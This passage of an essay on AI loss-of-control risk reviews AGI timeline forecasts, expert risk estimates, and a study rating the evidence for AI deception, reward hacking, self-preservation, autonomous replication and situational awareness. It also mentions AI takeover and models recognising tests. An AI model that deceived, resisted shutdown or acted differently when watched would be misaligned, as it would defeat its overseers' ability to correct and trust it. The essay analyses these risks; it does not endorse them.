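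*Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* objects to rushing to build superintelligence without claiming that only humans matter. It expresses sympathy for people who are wary of prejudice against AI, but argues that rushing would ruin their hopes too.

The examples show that good intentions could go wrong, but not how often. An AI that learned from human writing might understand that people would hate an endlessly repeated day, but it would also have to care. How it came to power is some evidence of whether it does. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes argues that if developers had made AI care about people in the right way, it probably would not have taken over. An AI that seized power by force is therefore less likely to rule kindly than one that people gradually trusted with their decisions because it kept making good ones. Even after a gradual handover, people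 would be relying on the AI's goals staying good long after they could no longer correct them.

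## How soon such systems are expected

All these outcomes require AI much more capable than today's. An AI that could permanently disempower people would do no less harm in 2060 than in 2028, though some people dismiss these outcomes because they expect such AI to be decades away. The arrival date affects how long people have to prepare, and therefore how urgently they need to start.

A delay could still indirectly reduce or increase the harm, depending on how people used the extra time. By 2060 they might have installed air filters everywhere, written secure software and built robots that stop unless people renew their permission to operate. They might also have handed far more decisions to AI and built so many robots that an AI no longer needed anyone's help.

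### What the forecasts predict

Most forecasts are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has no agreed definition. *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the lab that became Google DeepMind, shortened his forecast in October 2026. Earlier that year he had said three to five years. In November, his co-founder Shane Legg gave "minimal AGI" a 65% chance of arriving before 2028 (Digg, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*). Another November forecast, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027", assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). The longest forecasts come from a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed them alongside superforecasters in April and May for *Experts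 and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

| Forecaster | What has to exist | When |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | A system with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Two to three years from October 2026 |
| Legg | "Minimal AGI", roughly a system that can do the mental tasks people typically can | 65% chance before 2028 |
| AI Futures Project | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
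| Panel of experts | AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| Superforecasters | The same | Median 2047, if before 2100 |

Different definitions don't explain the disagreement, because the AI Futures Project sets the highest bar and still gives one of the earliest dates.

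Respondents estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and then the year in which this would happen if it did. The median expert gave an 80% chance. The experts' median forecast for the year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Because these dates assume that it happens before 2100, the chances must be multiplied by 80%, which gives 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The chance therefore reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. This is a rough calculation because it combines median answers to two questions.

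Even these forecasts don't justify waiting. If a government started a 12-year programme in 2027 to secure its hospitals and power grids, the experts' figures imply about a one in five chance that AGI would arrive before the programme ended.

Dangerous AI might arrive earlier or later than AGI, because the argument about losing control requires somewhat different abilities. An AI could surpass everyone at strategy, political influence and technical development but fail the panel's test because it is a mediocre therapist. It could also pass the test by beating 90% of professionals without matching the best strategists.

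Forecasts also depend heavily on who answers the survey. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group of forecasters, half of whom expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. About 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, but only about 15% of the whole group had more than five years of it. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction. People with those views may be more likely to join such a survey.

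### How well earlier forecasts have done

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated how quickly AI would improve. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a famous open mathematics problem until about 2054. OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one in September 2026 (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*). Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

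AI has also nearly reached the expert panel's median forecast for the end of 2026, which was an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Three days before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could already manage tasks of 3.1 hours.

This is a good reason to move the panel's 2050 date earlier, but it is not enough to determine by how much. The biggest surprises came in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check many of the answers. Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment, which fits the view that new technology spreads slowly.

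The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Three months later, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The November update concerns a harder milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, gave a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. All the forecasters now think it will probably arrive in 2027. The main reason for the change was METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. The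 chance of so much AI-driven acceleration by November was less than 4% in even the most aggressive version of the group's earlier model.

Other people also changed their minds. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Many of these changes followed the same METR report, so they don't independently confirm each other.

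### The case for a longer wait

The economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that evidence about AI research can't settle when AI will surpass people at everything else. An AI researcher can test a new training method by running it, but learning to rescue a failing company or negotiate a peace treaty may require data from business or diplomacy that could take years to collect. Tadepalli finds this bottleneck plausible but doesn't claim to have shown that it exists.

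His argument is relevant to how harmful losing control would be, as well as to timing. If he is right, AI could for a time surpass people at technical development but not at politics or strategy, and people might recover from losing control of such a system. However, a superhuman AI researcher might find ways for AI to learn from much less data.

Tadepalli also doubts that AI has made researchers as productive as some of them say. Anthropic's staff informally reported working about 12 times as fast with AI. He calculates that if the speed-up were even sevenfold, Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best AI. The 98% figure follows if working seven times as fast is worth having 7², or 49, times as many people, since one forty-ninth is about 2%.

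OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question. The median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount to use the newest AI rather than GPT-5.2. On the same assumption, that implies a speed-up of

1 ÷ √(1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.3

The figures of 1.3 and 7 differ greatly, but they aren't quite comparable. GPT-5.2 was already useful, so the OpenAI figure leaves out whatever that model contributed. The researchers also worked at a different company with different models.

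Tadepalli adds that Google DeepMind's newest models have closed much of the gap with OpenAI's and Anthropic's public models, although DeepMind's results on automating research look more like OpenAI's than like the acceleration METR described at Anthropic. If AI-driven research already determined which company was ahead, DeepMind should have fallen further behind. He concedes that its rivals may have better models that they haven't released.

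These are strong reasons not to be confident that superintelligence will arrive by 2027, but much weaker reasons to expect it around 2050, because it could still arrive in the early 2030s even if collecting data delayed it by several years.

### What experts make of the evidence

The first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, recorded broad agreement that AI at the time could not cause a full loss of control. Some experts considered a loss of control within the next several years implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it only modestly likely but worth attention because it would be so severe.

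In the February 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 could slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. They note that leading systems still struggled to reason about physical space and to recover from basic errors in long tasks. The second weakness matters more here, because a takeover would be a very long task in which many things would go wrong. But their account quickly became outdated. They described agents that could reliably complete some coding tasks of about half an hour, and three months later METR's result for Mythos was three hours.

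In October 2026 Risto Uuk and five co-authors asked how good the experimental evidence is. Their study, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, covers 19 earlier studies and eight properties that might help an AI escape control:

| Property | Meaning | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Misleading people to reach a goal | Weakly plausible |
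| Reward hacking | Earning a reward without doing the intended task | Weakly plausible |
| Agency | Pursuing complex goals independently | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursuing the wrong goal in new situations | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Changing what people think or do | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown or modification | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Copying itself without help | Speculative |
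| Situational awareness | Understanding what it is and what situation it is in | Weakly implausible |

Three co-authors independently judged whether each experiment measured what it was supposed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would apply outside the laboratory. A study that clearly failed on any of these counted as speculative, however dramatic its result. None of the experiments did well on applying outside the laboratory.

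The overall rating, "weakly plausible", describes the strength of the evidence, not the probability of losing control, so it would fit either a 1% or a 50% chance. For the most dangerous properties, the evidence may never improve much, because nobody can responsibly release an AI to find out whether it would take over.

The review also covers only systems available up to mid-2025, and its rating for situational awareness already looks out of date. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released after the cut-off, sometimes recognised that it was being tested. Even for the systems the review covered, more generous scoring could have changed the rating to weakly plausible. The review excludes passive loss of control, so it provides no evidence about whether people will gradually hand over their decisions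 to AI.

### One researcher's 10%

Some of the best-known numbers are personal estimates. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, adds that Hubinger considered current risks low and was warning about a future without proper safeguards.

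This estimate is one informed person's judgement, which other people can't check as they could a measurement. It also combines the chance of a catastrophe with its severity. Greenblatt guessed that a takeover by misaligned AI would have about a 25% chance of causing extinction. If so, and if extinction could happen only through such a takeover, a 10% chance of extinction would require a 40% chance of a takeover. Someone who thought a takeover would nearly always kill everyone could reach the same 10% with a takeover risk only slightly above 10%.

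Franzen (2026), a technology journalist, takes the opposite view in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. He expects any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity to be intelligent enough to value it, and he worries more about people using AI to hurt each other. But intelligence might help an AI understand what people value without making the AI care about it.

Surveys of such opinions are easy to misread. International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) refers to one in five scientists in its headline, but to a 20% chance of a catastrophe within five years in its summary. The average estimate would be 20% if a fifth of scientists were certain of a catastrophe and the rest thought it impossible, or if every scientist gave it a 20% chance. The second case would show much wider concern.

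### Whether the warnings serve the companies

Company leaders may gain from describing their products as world-changing. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes The Economist's remark that some of the grandest claims about AI may have "at least one eye on marketing". Dramatic forecasts can attract investors, and safety rules can be easier for large companies to follow than for small rivals.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) applies this criticism to Amodei's call for slower development. He thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions, since Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. He also argues that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, for example by requiring rivals to adopt tests that Anthropic already runs.

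These are good reasons not to let Amodei write the rules, but they have little bearing on whether his warnings are true. Suppose someone puts the chance that AI will become as dangerous as a chief executive says at 20%. If the executive would give the warning 90% of the time when the danger was real and 60% of the time when it wasn't, hearing it should raise that chance to about 27%. If the executive would give it equally often either way, because it helped to sell shares, the chance should stay at 20% rather than fall.

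The leaders' record on timing is also better than the criticism suggests. Todd found that they had been only slightly too optimistic about the speed of progress. When they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months.

Some of the people who are worried have much less to gain. Coxon, for example, gave up his job. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a survey in which dozens of current and former officials gave at least a 10% chance that people would lose control of AI. Nearly half of the respondents had worked for the US Defense Department. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports another survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. These surveys show that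 concern extends well beyond the companies' leaders, though they don't show that the danger is real.

The criticism is stronger when applied to evidence that the companies control. Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR is not meaningfully independent of Anthropic because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. This matters for the forecasts as well as regulation, because the AI Futures Project relied heavily on METR's report, which Anthropic had redacted. Karpf points out that supervisors can work inside banks because the law requires banks to admit them. A similar law for AI companies would make future estimates of their progress easier to trust.
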